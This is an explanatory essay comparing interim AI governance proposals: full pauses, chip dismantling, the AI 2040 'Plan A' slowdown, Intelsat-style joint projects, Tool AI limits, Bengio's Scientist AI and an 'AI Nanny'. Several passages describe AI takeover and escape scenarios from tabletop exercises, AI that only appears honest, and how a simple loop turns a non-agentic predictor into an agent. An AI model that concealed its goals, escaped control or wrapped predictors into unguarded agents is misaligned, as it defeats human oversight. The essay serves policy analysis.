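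Plan S, the complete stop in *AI 2040*, has no fixed term either. It is a short storyline with no treaty text. Kokotajlo says in the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement that he gave it less detail than Plan A and left the ending ambiguous. The project still thinks Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

*Executive summary*, a digest of the scenario, gives two reasons to prefer Plan A to a complete pause. The first is that a complete pause would almost certainly fall apart within a few years or decades, and the race would then resume. The second is that no pause can stop every *covert project* (AI development hidden from the other parties), so a longer pause gives anyone who cheats more time to succeed.

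"A few years or decades" is a wide range. A halt that failed after three years would gain little, while one that lasted 30 would give alignment researchers a working lifetime. The objection also depends on a race being able to restart quickly, as it could if the chips were still in their data centres when the agreement ended. Some supporters of a halt would therefore get rid of the chips.

### Dismantling the chip supply chain

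A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement proposed that the United States, its allies and China destroy many of their AI chips, the factories that make them, the most advanced lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), and the equipment for building those machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams so that the knowledge of how to run the industry was lost. The commenter estimates that if the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, during which diplomats could try to revive the agreement.

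The proposal comes from distrust of regulators. The commenter imagines an American agency with 200 employees trying to work out whether an Indian company's data-preparation trick has made its model smarter. By the time officials act, several competitors have copied the trick, and the president has turned to other matters. The commenter doubts that such an agency could do more than halve the speed of algorithmic progress. Governments are better at finding and controlling physical objects such as chips and factories.

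Kokotajlo thought the idea might be as good as Plan A or better, but he was unsure because a covert project would matter more. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would be small compared with the world's open ones and would give its owner little advantage, but in a world without an AI industry it might be far ahead of everyone. He imagines such a project still running in 2040, while negotiators argue over how to restart AI safely. Its methods have become 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030, so its 100,000 chips can do what 1 to 10 million would have done then, and it is a few years from automating AI research.

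The commenter replied that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and a covert project could not buy replacements. Governments frightened enough to blow up their own factories would be unlikely to start a covert project, and their spies would probably find anyone else's. Even a successful project would need robots and new factories to turn its AI into military power, which would be conspicuous in a world with little computing. Under Plan A, by contrast, a hidden AI smarter than the public ones could try to take over existing data centres and robots.

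The point about worn-out chips is good, but its strength depends on how many spares the project had hidden and how hard it ran its chips. The project Kokotajlo describes would also have to do ten years of research without being discovered. He says his group's model of such cases does not give an obvious answer.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips as well. They accept that a country might then need a decade or more to build what superintelligence requires. They rejected the idea because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, so destroying them would sacrifice useful services for a safety margin the world may not need. The margin would also shrink if methods improved, so a world without chip factories might still need restrictions on research.

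The financial cost is in dispute too. The commenter first guessed that the stock market crash under Plan A would be at least half as bad as the one dismantling would cause. Another participant replied that a century's delay should cost investors far more than a decade's, especially as Plan A includes rapid growth. The commenter conceded the point and now puts the initial crash under Plan A at 30 to 50 per cent of the one from dismantling.

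This stems from a disagreement about what a long pause is good for. The commenter hopes that the next hundred years will bring the world as much democracy and peace as the last hundred brought Europe, and that the great powers of 2126 could then restart AI on friendly terms. Another participant replied that a deal achieves much less than Plan A if AI hardly advances and does little useful work while it lasts. Dismantling makes sense for people who expect the world to improve without better AI, or who have some other plan for the time.

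### Making people smarter first

For some supporters of a halt, that plan is human intelligence enhancement, using genetics, brain implants or other technology to raise people's mental abilities. They think alignment may be too hard for people as they are now. One advocate writes that we could be further from solving it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. According to another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky considers enhancing adults the most important work after an AI pause begins.

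The advocate asks readers to imagine that everyone's IQ were 45 points, or three standard deviations, lower. People would then probably never notice that superintelligence was dangerous. A population 45 points above ours might likewise see options that we cannot. Someone who is drunk or tired puts off irreversible decisions, and on this view humanity should put off superintelligence for the same reason.

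Kokotajlo left intelligence enhancement out of Plan S because he thinks it matters less than its supporters do. The world could also prepare through better public debate, reliable lie detectors or monitoring that respects privacy. He doubts that smarter people would be more careful, since many of the people racing to build superintelligence at Anthropic and OpenAI are already highly intelligent. Enhanced children might just build it sooner. The advocate answers that most enhanced people would want to stop the few who raced. Whether they succeeded would depend partly on who controlled the chips, so enhancement makes controls on computation more important.

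Kokotajlo also thinks the plan would take too long. Raising the whole world by three standard deviations would require most parents to accept a technology that many now find abhorrent, and he expects them to wait until the first enhanced children have grown up. He thinks it would take at least about 40 years, and that success would be very unlikely even after 60.

A small group of exceptionally able researchers might be enough, and could arrive sooner. Gene editing and brain implants are both speculative ways to produce them. A researcher who once argued that gene editing could make adults much smarter now calls that article "very overly optimistic", because editing the brain's genes and delivering the edits would both take major breakthroughs. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, so editing genes that matter during childhood may have little effect later.

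Advocates have more hope for reprogenetics (selecting or changing the genes of embryos). One of them thinks that the first generation would very likely gain two standard deviations, and fairly likely three to six or more. This estimate comes from a forum and is not based on any trial in people, and its author admits that the effects of many genes may not add up. The gene-editing researcher expects some version to work within about two decades. Children born then would need roughly another 20 years before they could do research, so a halt that began now would have to last about 40 years before they could help. MIRI's treaty could in principle last that long, but the 20 years in *A Narrow Path* would end at about the time the first children were born.

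## How would a slowdown that stops at human-expert level work?

Plan A, the centrepiece of *AI 2040*, would let companies build AI systems as good as the best human experts, stop there, and set huge numbers of those systems to work on alignment. This would supply extra alignment researchers sooner than enhancing human intelligence could. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it, according to *AI 2040 Plan A thread*.

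Plan A is a recommendation, and the AI Futures Project stresses in its announcement that it is not predicting governments will follow the plan. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls that forecast remarkably accurate so far and adds that Greenblatt's predictions about AI in 2025 ranked second out of 413 entries. This record is some reason to trust the authors on what AI will be able to do, but much less reason to trust them on what governments could agree to.

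*AI 2040* also contains a lot of forecasting. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in late July 2026, Kokotajlo says the main policies are recommendations and almost everything else is what the authors expect would follow from them. In the scenario, for example, the American government pays foreigners a smaller dividend than its own citizens. The authors would prefer equal payments in the long run, but they doubt that voters would share that preference.

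Lawfare introduces the method as "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by working out in detail how it might go in practice. The method forces authors to deal with problems that are easy to miss in a list of principles, such as what the data centres do while diplomats negotiate. But the authors must choose a single outcome at every step. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten that the United States makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave as they naturally would. A sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, describes the result as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and says the real future will probably be harder for people to understand.

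### The president's options

In the scenario, AI is the main issue of the 2028 American election, and the next president has five options. Under Plan D, the default, companies keep racing and hand more and more of their research to AI. Under Plan C, the United States lets safety rules delay it, but only by the few months it leads China. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects to extend that lead. Plan S stops AI development, and Plan A slows it by agreement with China.

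In short storylines for Plans B, C and D, the United States and China negotiate but fail to reach a deal. Each time, China leaves the talks because the United States will not let it check American compliance. Plan A therefore starts with inspection.

### The deal, the rising ceiling and the stop

In the scenario, both countries agree in 2029 to declare where their AI chips are, and for about six months nobody trains new models while engineers set up the monitoring. *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this halt to MIRI's proposal, because inspectors can enforce it by counting chips and visiting sites, without seeing anyone's algorithms. Data centres keep serving customers because engineers have fitted them with equipment that prevents large training runs.

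Nobody has built that equipment at scale yet. Kokotajlo says that governments could start without it by sending people to check that the machines are off, but the world would lose the use of those machines for the 6 to 18 months that a crash programme to build it would take. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

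Since publication, Kokotajlo has changed his mind about how to begin, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. He suggests, for example, that leading companies use at most 20 per cent of their compute for research and training, and the rest for customers. He thinks they now use about half for research and training, so the rule would cut that amount by about three-fifths. He guesses that progress would slow by 25 to 50 per cent. China might take the offer more seriously if the United States had already restricted its own companies. The change also fixes a timing problem, because the deal in the scenario begins only after Kokotajlo's median date for automated AI research.

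Training resumes in the early 2030s, in new data centres that the other parties can monitor. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this stage as growing a mature regime out of a crude stopgap deal. Existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still build and sell the models. In Alexander's account, the United States and China raise the capability ceiling together and at the same rate. Most other major countries join within a year or two, and the members call themselves the Consortium. Each government regulates its own companies, without a global regulator, and the others can see what it allows.

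The Consortium tries to get most of the improvement from larger training runs and to hold back new methods, because governments can destroy chips but nobody can uninvent a method. Kokotajlo also suspects that new designs are more likely than larger versions of old ones to make an AI misaligned. With plenty of compute, developers could also use a safer design that needed ten times as much.

Suppose a Chinese company is working on a method that would let AI systems learn on the job but might also stop existing alignment techniques from working. Rival companies and foreign governments would see the research and could object. If the Chinese regulator still allowed it, the United States could protest, bargain or impose tariffs, and would consider destroying data centres only if the danger seemed extreme. Kokotajlo expects a lot of yelling at first and hopes a more formal process will develop.

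Plan A's approval rule is looser than that of MIRI's draft treaty, which requires both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve a large training run. Under Plan A, a company can go ahead if its own government permits the work and no other government objects strongly enough. A disputed project is therefore more likely to proceed under Plan A than under the treaty. That might make Plan A easier for governments to accept, but it would also make the ceiling easier to raise.

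In the story, AI reaches the level at which the Consortium stops making it more capable in the mid-2030s. The authors call this level "top-expert-dominating AI", and Kokotajlo asks listeners to imagine a system exactly as good as a top human expert at basically every profession. Without the deal, companies would have reached it in 2030. Elsewhere in the interview, Kokotajlo places this second pause in the late 2030s. The pause ends when researchers have solved the relevant alignment problems, which happens by 2040.

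### The four principles

Kokotajlo's first principle, which he considers the most important, is to buy time. The deal bans intelligence explosions so that progress continues at roughly the pace of recent decades. He expects that developers will need to stop and reassess several times before superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. The few months that Plan C allows would probably not be enough.

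The second principle is to publish research. Companies would release the activity logs of their training data centres, including the design of each model, how they trained it and what they did to align it. Customers' conversations would stay private. So would the models' weights, because anyone with the weights could remove a model's safeguards. Kokotajlo compares the published records to the ingredient list on food. Outsiders could check whether a company had trained its AI to favour the company or a politician, and alignment researchers could learn from one another's results.

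Companies guard these secrets closely, and Kokotajlo thinks publication is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. The United States would also give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He replies that a company could do a lot between an auditor's monthly visits, and that a few auditors are easier to corrupt or fool than the whole research community.

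*AI 2040 transparency plan* considers, as compromises, letting companies redact part of what they publish or keep their algorithms secret altogether. Redaction would make some secrets safer, but the quality of public debate would depend on what companies left out. If the algorithms were secret, the public could not properly discuss whether a new model was safe. During a complete halt, nobody would need to publish anything, because there would be no new large-scale research to judge.

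The third principle is to spread AI across many companies and countries. It mostly follows from the first two, because others can catch up when the leaders move slowly and publish their methods. At an ordinary pace of progress, a company six months ahead would have only slightly better products, but during an intelligence explosion it might have an overwhelming lead. Kokotajlo also wants AI companies to automate other jobs before their own, which would give society time to get used to capable AI before it took over AI research.

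The fourth principle is to keep progress reversible. The world would go on building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal broke down, companies could resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before. The parties would therefore arrange for the data centres built since the deal to be destroyed if it collapsed.

The second and fourth principles conflict. Destroying chips would not remove the published methods, and after several years many more companies would know how to build AI close to the ceiling. Limiting new methods would reduce this problem but not solve it. Kokotajlo answers that the world would also keep what it had learned about alignment, so a race that resumed in the 2030s might be somewhat less dangerous than one that had never paused.

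### Why stop at the level of top experts?

The plan relies on containment. Its authors think people could control AI of roughly human ability well enough to get useful work from it, even if its goals were somewhat wrong, but could not control a superintelligence this way.

The same systems might be able to finish the alignment research. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone. But a billion AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people would do 100 billion researcher-years of work every year, and he finds it plausible that they would solve the problem within a few years. Alexander imagines tens of billions of researcher-years in total.

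The real speed-up would be smaller than these numbers, because some experiments take time however fast the researchers think, and people have to check the results before they rely on them. Kokotajlo similarly expects social change to be much slower than the AIs' speed would suggest, because people still think at their usual pace.

The AI systems doing the research must also aim to solve the problem. The plan therefore has two steps. Human researchers, helped by AI where that is safe, would first build systems that behave honestly for reasons the researchers broadly understand, though with no guarantee that the honesty will last in every situation. Those systems would then look for a solution that researchers could trust for more powerful AI, perhaps one with a mathematical proof.

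Kokotajlo reports that MIRI's researchers expect the plan to fail during the first step. They think decision-makers would approve a system that only seemed honest and then rely on its research. This disagreement matters more than the number of AI systems doing research, because a billion dishonest ones would be worse than none.

Philosophy is a separate gap. An AI that helps decide what a superintelligence should value has to be good at moral questions as well as engineering. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, a discussion of the scenario on the Alignment Forum, one of the authors agrees that making AI philosophically competent may be very difficult and wishes the group had thought about it more carefully. The plan mostly relies on many people having years to work with human-level AI and, with luck, making progress.

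Whether AI could stay at this level for years is also in doubt. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that millions of AIs as good as top experts would produce a superintelligence within a few years. The plan's own estimate is that only two months would separate expert-level AI from superintelligence on the default path. This does not refute the plan, which relies on governments to forbid that step. But with so short a gap, a small mistake in setting the ceiling could be serious.

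The ceiling is also hard to define. AI improves faster at some tasks than at others, so a system that matched the best experts in its weakest subject would probably be far beyond them in its strongest. And a billion copies working at 100 times human speed could do things no human organisation can, even if each copy were no better than one expert. To keep their combined abilities at a human level, regulators would have to limit the number of copies and their speed as well as the ability of each one.

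### Doubling the economy every year

During the stop, companies continue to build chips and robots. In the economic argument, Kokotajlo treats AI systems as a population of workers who do desk jobs first and then, with robots, physical ones. The human population grows by at most a per cent or two a year, while factories might double the number of AI workers once or twice a year.

To see how the effect would build up, suppose that AI does 1 per cent of the economy's work and that the amount it does quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 2 per cent. The whole economy then grows by about 5 per cent in the first year, which is fast but has precedents. After a little over three years AI does half of the work, and the economy grows by about 150 per cent in the following year. This assumes that output rises in step with the number of AI workers. Shortages of energy, land or raw materials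 would slow growth.

In the scenario, growth reaches about 85 per cent a year in 2032–33. Governments limit it to about one doubling a year by capping the number of chips and robots and letting companies trade the permits. Kokotajlo does not count this cap among the core principles. Alexander says one reason for it is that China might fear conquest if the American economy grew faster than its own. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the American economy would grow about ninefold relative to the Chinese economy in ten years.

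By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work. The government uses its permit income to pay everyone a citizens' dividend, which by Alexander's account rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steeply falling prices. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, whereas an economy that doubled annually would only quadruple. The dividend might grow faster than the economy if the government paid out a larger share of AI income, but the dollar figures are better read as an illustration of abundance than as an estimate.

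Kokotajlo expects people to like the wealth but to find the social changes "bewildering and scary". Political parties and ideologies might fall apart and re-form around questions that hardly anyone asks today. He thinks even a complete stop at today's level would be followed by 20 years of change as large as the internet brought. He counts the calmer life under Plan S as a real advantage.

This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use the interim period for reflection. An economy that doubled every year from 2033 to 2040 would end up 128 times as large. People would have AI advisers to help them think, but they would be deciding what kind of future they want while their work, politics and beliefs were changing.

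### The odds and the tabletop exercises

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The authors put the chance of adoption at 5 to 20 per cent, so the chance that the world adopts something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe is only about 4 to 17 per cent. Kokotajlo still recommends the plan because he thinks that under present conditions AI is more likely than not to turn on people.

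The group has also run about 100 tabletop exercises on possible futures, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Most scenarios began a few months before AI automated AI research. The games covered about a year in six or seven turns, and the organisers asked players to do what they thought their characters would really do.

These games usually resembled *AI 2027*. The United States raced China, American companies raced one another, and the president and the companies struggled over who controlled the AI. By the end there was usually a superintelligence that could take over if it wanted to. In one game, AIs at several companies warned that they could not safely build their successors and recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told them to go faster.

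In quite a few games, the American and Chinese players suddenly agreed to shut AI down, usually after a disaster and usually too late. Three or four of these games stopped in much the same situation. An international body controlled most of the world's compute and was working out how to restart AI slowly, one or both governments had a small covert project, and a rogue AI was moving between laptops to escape the police.

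About ten exercises began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. They went much better on average, but several ended badly. In roughly two, the players limited compute without publishing research. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research made little progress. After a couple of years, a new American administration removed the limits and a misaligned superintelligence took over. In another exercise, the AI did what its controllers wanted, and the American president used it to become a dictator and divide the world with China's leader.

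Exercises like these are good for finding sequences of events that planners have overlooked. The compute-only games show one way a deal could hold for years and leave the world hardly any safer. Kokotajlo also takes the sudden shutdowns as a sign that governments may accept in a crisis what they now think impossible. He points out that a US-Soviet alliance was out of the question until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

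These games are a poor way to measure probabilities. The person playing the AI decided whether it was aligned, so the games are no evidence of how likely misalignment is. The organisers used some of the exercises to write *AI 2027*, so the games' resemblance to it proves little. The ten or so Plan A games assumed that both governments wanted a deal, and getting them to want one may be the hardest part. With so few games, even if they were a fair sample of possible futures, three failures in ten would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

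### What if regulators approve something dangerous?

Kokotajlo thinks that if governments adopted Plan A, the most likely way for it to fail would be for regulators to approve a dangerous AI that they believed was safe. He worries about this more than about the deal breaking down. The danger is greatest in the first years, when regulators have the least experience. They might defer to the companies, misunderstand a technical argument or be too keen to see the programme succeed. Even if all the monitoring worked properly, the people in charge could still explain away a warning.

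Kokotajlo replies that anyone who lets companies build superintelligence runs this risk. He argues that Plan A at least gives regulators more time and far more information than they would have in a race. A company that wants approval will argue that its system is safe, but its rivals can read the same records and have a reason to point out faults to regulators, much as lawyers argue for opposite sides in court. Under Plans B, C and D, he says, regulators would know less or would not exist, and companies would largely judge themselves. He recommends Plan S to anyone who still finds the risk too high.

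This is a good answer to supporters of the faster plans. It is weaker against supporters of a halt, as Kokotajlo accepts, because a halt does not require regulators to approve more capable systems.

The comparison with a court also has a limit. A company has strong reason to expose a rival's dangerous project, but much less reason to object when governments propose to raise the ceiling for everyone, because it would profit too. The companies might therefore all argue for the same side on the decision that matters most. Publication would also not help much against an AI that hid its goals, because the records might show nothing wrong. Without clear evidence of danger, independent scientists would then have to persuade governments to wait while the economy was doubling every year.

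## Could a joint project, limits on the kind of AI built, or an AI enforcer serve instead?

Under Plan A, regulators judge a stream of requests from competing companies. Under MIRI's treaty, two rival governments have to agree on every large training run. Other proposals would change what there is to regulate. Governments could merge frontier development into one jointly owned project, or allow very capable AI but ban the kind that acts on its own. The most radical proposal is to build an AI to enforce the rules.

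### Intelsat's temporary terms

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests Intelsat as a model for an international AI project. The models people usually think of are the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites, and its founders ran it for more than eight years on terms they had agreed from the start to replace.

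In 1962 the US Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a communications satellite network with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements for the network. Votes depended on each member's expected use of the satellites, which the founders estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. This suited the United States, which began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, partly because calls to Hawaii and Guam counted towards its share.

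The United States had a majority of the votes and could veto any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes as well. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If a dispute over matters such as the budget, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. The United States could then go ahead with the support of those three allies alone, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

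The interim agreements required the United States to convene talks on definitive agreements. The talks began in February 1969, Japan and Australia moved them forward with a compromise, and the new terms took effect in February 1973.

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 60.1% at first, and never below 50.5% | At most 40%, however much the country used the system |
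| Manager of the system | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Possible, through an agreed procedure |

The Europeans disliked the 1964 terms. They had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, and Europe's first launcher did not arrive until 1979. Membership gave them satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the inventions. They could also wait, because everyone expected the American lead to shrink and Europe's bargaining position to improve.

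The United States could have built the satellite network alone. But it wanted a quick success after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, and goodwill in developing countries, which a system imposed by one country would not have earned. It also cared most about the early decisions. The telephone company AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served rich countries. Control in the first years let the American government choose geostationary satellites instead. Its negotiators expected to accept weaker terms later in return, and tried to delay them for as long as they could.

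So each side accepted terms it disliked in exchange for control, or the prospect of it, at the time it wanted control most. This worked because both sides agreed on which way the balance of power was moving.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* bases a proposal on this history. A small group of democratic countries would found the project, with the United States holding 52 per cent of the votes, and would ban frontier training elsewhere. Without a close competitor, the project could slow down and work on alignment. Shared control of the chips and model weights would make it harder for one country's leaders to use the AI to become dictators. Where possible, the founders would avoid locking in major decisions.

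But the balance of power may move the other way this time. In an intelligence explosion, the leader's advantage could grow every month, and the allies might have nothing left to bargain with by the time they renegotiated. Forethought accepts that the United States would be less willing to give up later influence if it expected its dominance to increase. It leaves open whether anyone could enforce a promise against a member with a decisive advantage.

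It also points out that the allies start with more leverage than they had in 1964. American companies depend on Taiwanese and Dutch suppliers for their chips, whereas the United States needed no foreign technology to launch satellites. That is a good reply for the early years, but the allies' leverage would fade once the project had all the chips it needed. They would be safer if the renegotiation came well before superintelligence, or if much of the hardware were in their own countries.

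China is a further difficulty. The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat, and the rival system it launched in 1971 remained small. But an AI project that excluded China would leave out the second-strongest developer and give it strong reason to race. Including China might ease the race, but it would slow negotiations and make members more reluctant to share technology with military uses. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspects that no multilateral project could stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might be reason enough to reject the idea. Forethought suggests giving full access only to a few founders and less to everyone else. This would better protect the project's secrets, but countries with limited access would have less reason to give up their own projects.

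Intelsat is also a precedent for sharing control of something that its members wanted to build quickly. It achieved global coverage five years after its founding, and nothing in its voting rules required it to go slowly. A joint AI project could likewise choose to be cautious but would not have to be. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments instead halt frontier development first, and say they may later allow a single international project to proceed slowly under the halt.

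### One country's project, or nobody's

If governments can't agree on terms, one of them may build advanced AI alone, or private companies may carry on much as they do now. Barnett and Scher compare both possibilities with a halt and with a standoff in which rival states threaten to sabotage one another's projects, rating the risk of four kinds of catastrophe under each.

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in of a bad regime or bad values |
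|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who support a halt, and the loss-of-control column depends on their belief that alignment is very hard. Someone who thought alignment was easy would lower the ratings in that column. The national project would still look dangerous, because the risks of war and lock-in come from one country trying to dominate the rest. A halt has drawbacks too. Central control of chips could serve an authoritarian government, and Barnett and Scher also list as a drawback that a halt is "not a complete strategy".

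In the national project, the American government takes charge of AI development and races to superintelligence. It then uses the resulting military or economic power to stop everyone else's projects. Barnett and Scher think that a government that succeeded should stabilise the world and allow time for reflection. In that case the project would lead to an interim regime run by one country.

They doubt that it would get this far, and list seven ways for it to fail:

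- the American lead is too small;
- terrorists or hostile states get hold of the technology;
- other powers respond with war or sabotage;
- progress stalls for lack of chips or ideas;
- the AI is misaligned;
- superintelligence does not bring a decisive advantage, perhaps because rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons;
- the country's leaders use the AI to seize power, or cannot bring themselves to use it at all.

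Some of these dangers grow as the project succeeds. The closer it comes to superintelligence, the more reason Russia and China have to attack it. An interim regime needs to hold for years, but a national project is safe from its rivals only once it has finished, so its managers would always have a reason to hurry.

Barnett and Scher would like such a project to notice the danger and switch to organising a halt. It would already have some of what a halt needs, including tight security, export controls and few developers to stop. But the switch would be hard, because the people in charge might have to give up their power and would have to convince rivals that they had really stopped.

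Light regulation provokes China less than a military project would, because companies selling products look like ordinary commerce. It may also spread power among several developers, but Barnett and Scher call this effect unclear because someone could still use AI to seize power. Overall, they consider light regulation untenable because they expect governments to step in and because companies cannot protect their models from foreign intelligence services without help.

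They can imagine three acceptable endings, none of which simply continues the present situation. One country or company might gain enough power to impose controls on everyone. Defensive technology might improve so fast that nobody could do much harm with AI, although this seems unlikely for biological weapons, which are easier to make than to defend against. Or the major powers might reach a verified agreement.

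### Banning a combination of abilities

A government that wanted most of the benefits of AI without superintelligence could restrict what kind of system developers build. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025). He argues that the worst dangers arise when one system combines high autonomy, wide generality and high intelligence. People have all three, so a machine that also had them could replace people.

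Systems with only two of the three properties (autonomy, generality and high capability) would remain legal, with suitable precautions. A self-driving car is autonomous and good at its job but can do little else. A modest personal assistant might be general and autonomous without being very capable. A question-answering system could be highly capable and general if it only answered questions. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" and believes they could provide almost everything people want from AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4.

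The first of the plan's two kinds of rule is a set of hard limits on computation, meant to prevent superintelligence. No more than 10²⁷ FLOP could go into any model. That is a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and more than any developer had used when Aguirre wrote. No system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100 chips. Limiting speed would also help with Plan A's problem of many fast copies working together.

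Aguirre doubts that these limits would prevent AGI unless governments set them quite low, so he relies on liability and licensing to prevent it. The maker of a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm it did, even if nobody could prove negligence. Every company involved in building it would share the liability, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. A developer could avoid the strict rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Licensing would come later, with the strictest conditions for the most capable systems.

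Aguirre expects this to hold because executives would be personally liable for the risk of building AGI, and because so few companies make AI chips. Chips could be designed to connect only to approved chips, or to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licence. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker against a company that expects to earn more from AGI than any court could make it pay, and a lawsuit would be useless after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Aguirre agrees that liability isn't enough by itself, and wants it mainly because legislators could act on it faster than they could set up a regulator.

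The conclusion of *Keep the Future Human* allows people to go further later if there are strong safety guarantees and a meaningful global dialogue. So the plan can serve as an interim regime, though Aguirre does not say how anyone would know the guarantees were strong enough.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to develop powerful AI that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its intelligence, its ability to act on the world and its pursuit of goals. The "Scientist AI" it proposes would be intelligent but have no goals and very little ability to act.

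Scientist AI would combine a world model, which proposes theories that explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Suppose two theories explain the data about a new drug equally well, but one implies that the drug is harmless and the other that it is fatal. A system that settled on one theory might recommend the drug, whereas Scientist AI should report about a 50 per cent chance of death.

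Today's language models learn to imitate what people write, including lies and schemes for getting power. Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence in its training data as something somebody wrote, and infer why they wrote it. For example, it would treat "AI will never surpass humans" as evidence about the writer's beliefs rather than as a fact.

Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to stay free of goals because each question has a single correct probability, given the theories and the data. A perfectly trained system could not distort its answers to influence people. Users could ask it to predict a world in which it did not exist, so that it could not make its own forecasts come true. More computing power should bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities, whereas it makes a misaligned agent more dangerous. These guarantees are strongest for a perfectly trained system,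 which real training only approximates.

As part of an interim regime, Scientist AI could do some of the work that expert-level AI does in Plan A. It could help people study how to build superintelligence safely, with less risk that the AI was secretly working against them. Bengio and colleagues also hope that governments would agree on limits more easily if they could get many of AI's benefits without building agents.

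### Does the boundary hold?

Turning a permitted system into a forbidden one takes little work. Someone chooses a goal and asks the system which action is most likely to achieve it. A simple program carries out the action, reports the result and asks again. The model is unchanged and still only answers questions, but together with the program it acts on the world in pursuit of a goal.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same loop and say that a bad actor might use it for military or economic gain. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a more recent paper from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, gives a formal argument that the predicting system would not develop goals of its own, but states that these guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor inside an agent. Aguirre also writes in a note that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable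 system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests systems that plan poorly, or that avoid answering questions about what to do. Either limit would make the system less useful, and a user could get around the second by asking for predictions instead of advice.

One response is to allow agents but have Scientist AI check their actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the consequences, and the surrounding system allows the action only if the estimated risk is low enough. The acceptable risk has to be very small because agents act often. If the check allowed any action with up to a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, agents that took a billion actions a day could cause up to a thousand serious harms daily.

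A check like this protects people who choose to use it, but someone who wants an unguarded agent will leave it out. Bengio and colleagues therefore also call for security around the system and laws against misuse. The authorities would have to keep the model's weights from being stolen, watch how customers used it and punish those who built the loop. They would face much the same tasks under a slowdown.

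A ban on agents is therefore much better at preventing accidents than deliberate violations. This is still valuable, because many people who fear AI mainly fear systems that develop harmful goals nobody intended. But the ban cannot replace limits on how capable the permitted systems are, because a thief could turn a question-answering system into an agent in an afternoon, and a more capable system would make a more dangerous agent.

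### The AI Nanny

An AI enforcer would not have to rely on inspectors or the patience of governments. In a September 2011 essay, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that some form of "AI Nanny" might well be humanity's best path. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) describes a mildly superhuman system with powers of surveillance. It would prevent the creation of far more intelligent AI, either forever or until people better understood how to create it well. It would also guard against other destructive technologies, such as engineered diseases.

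*Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963, lists some of the components of such an AI, including a worldwide surveillance network connected to it. The delay could last until a set time or until certain conditions were met. The AI would reinterpret its goals when people asked it to, stop any technology that would hinder it, and eventually hand over control to another AI.

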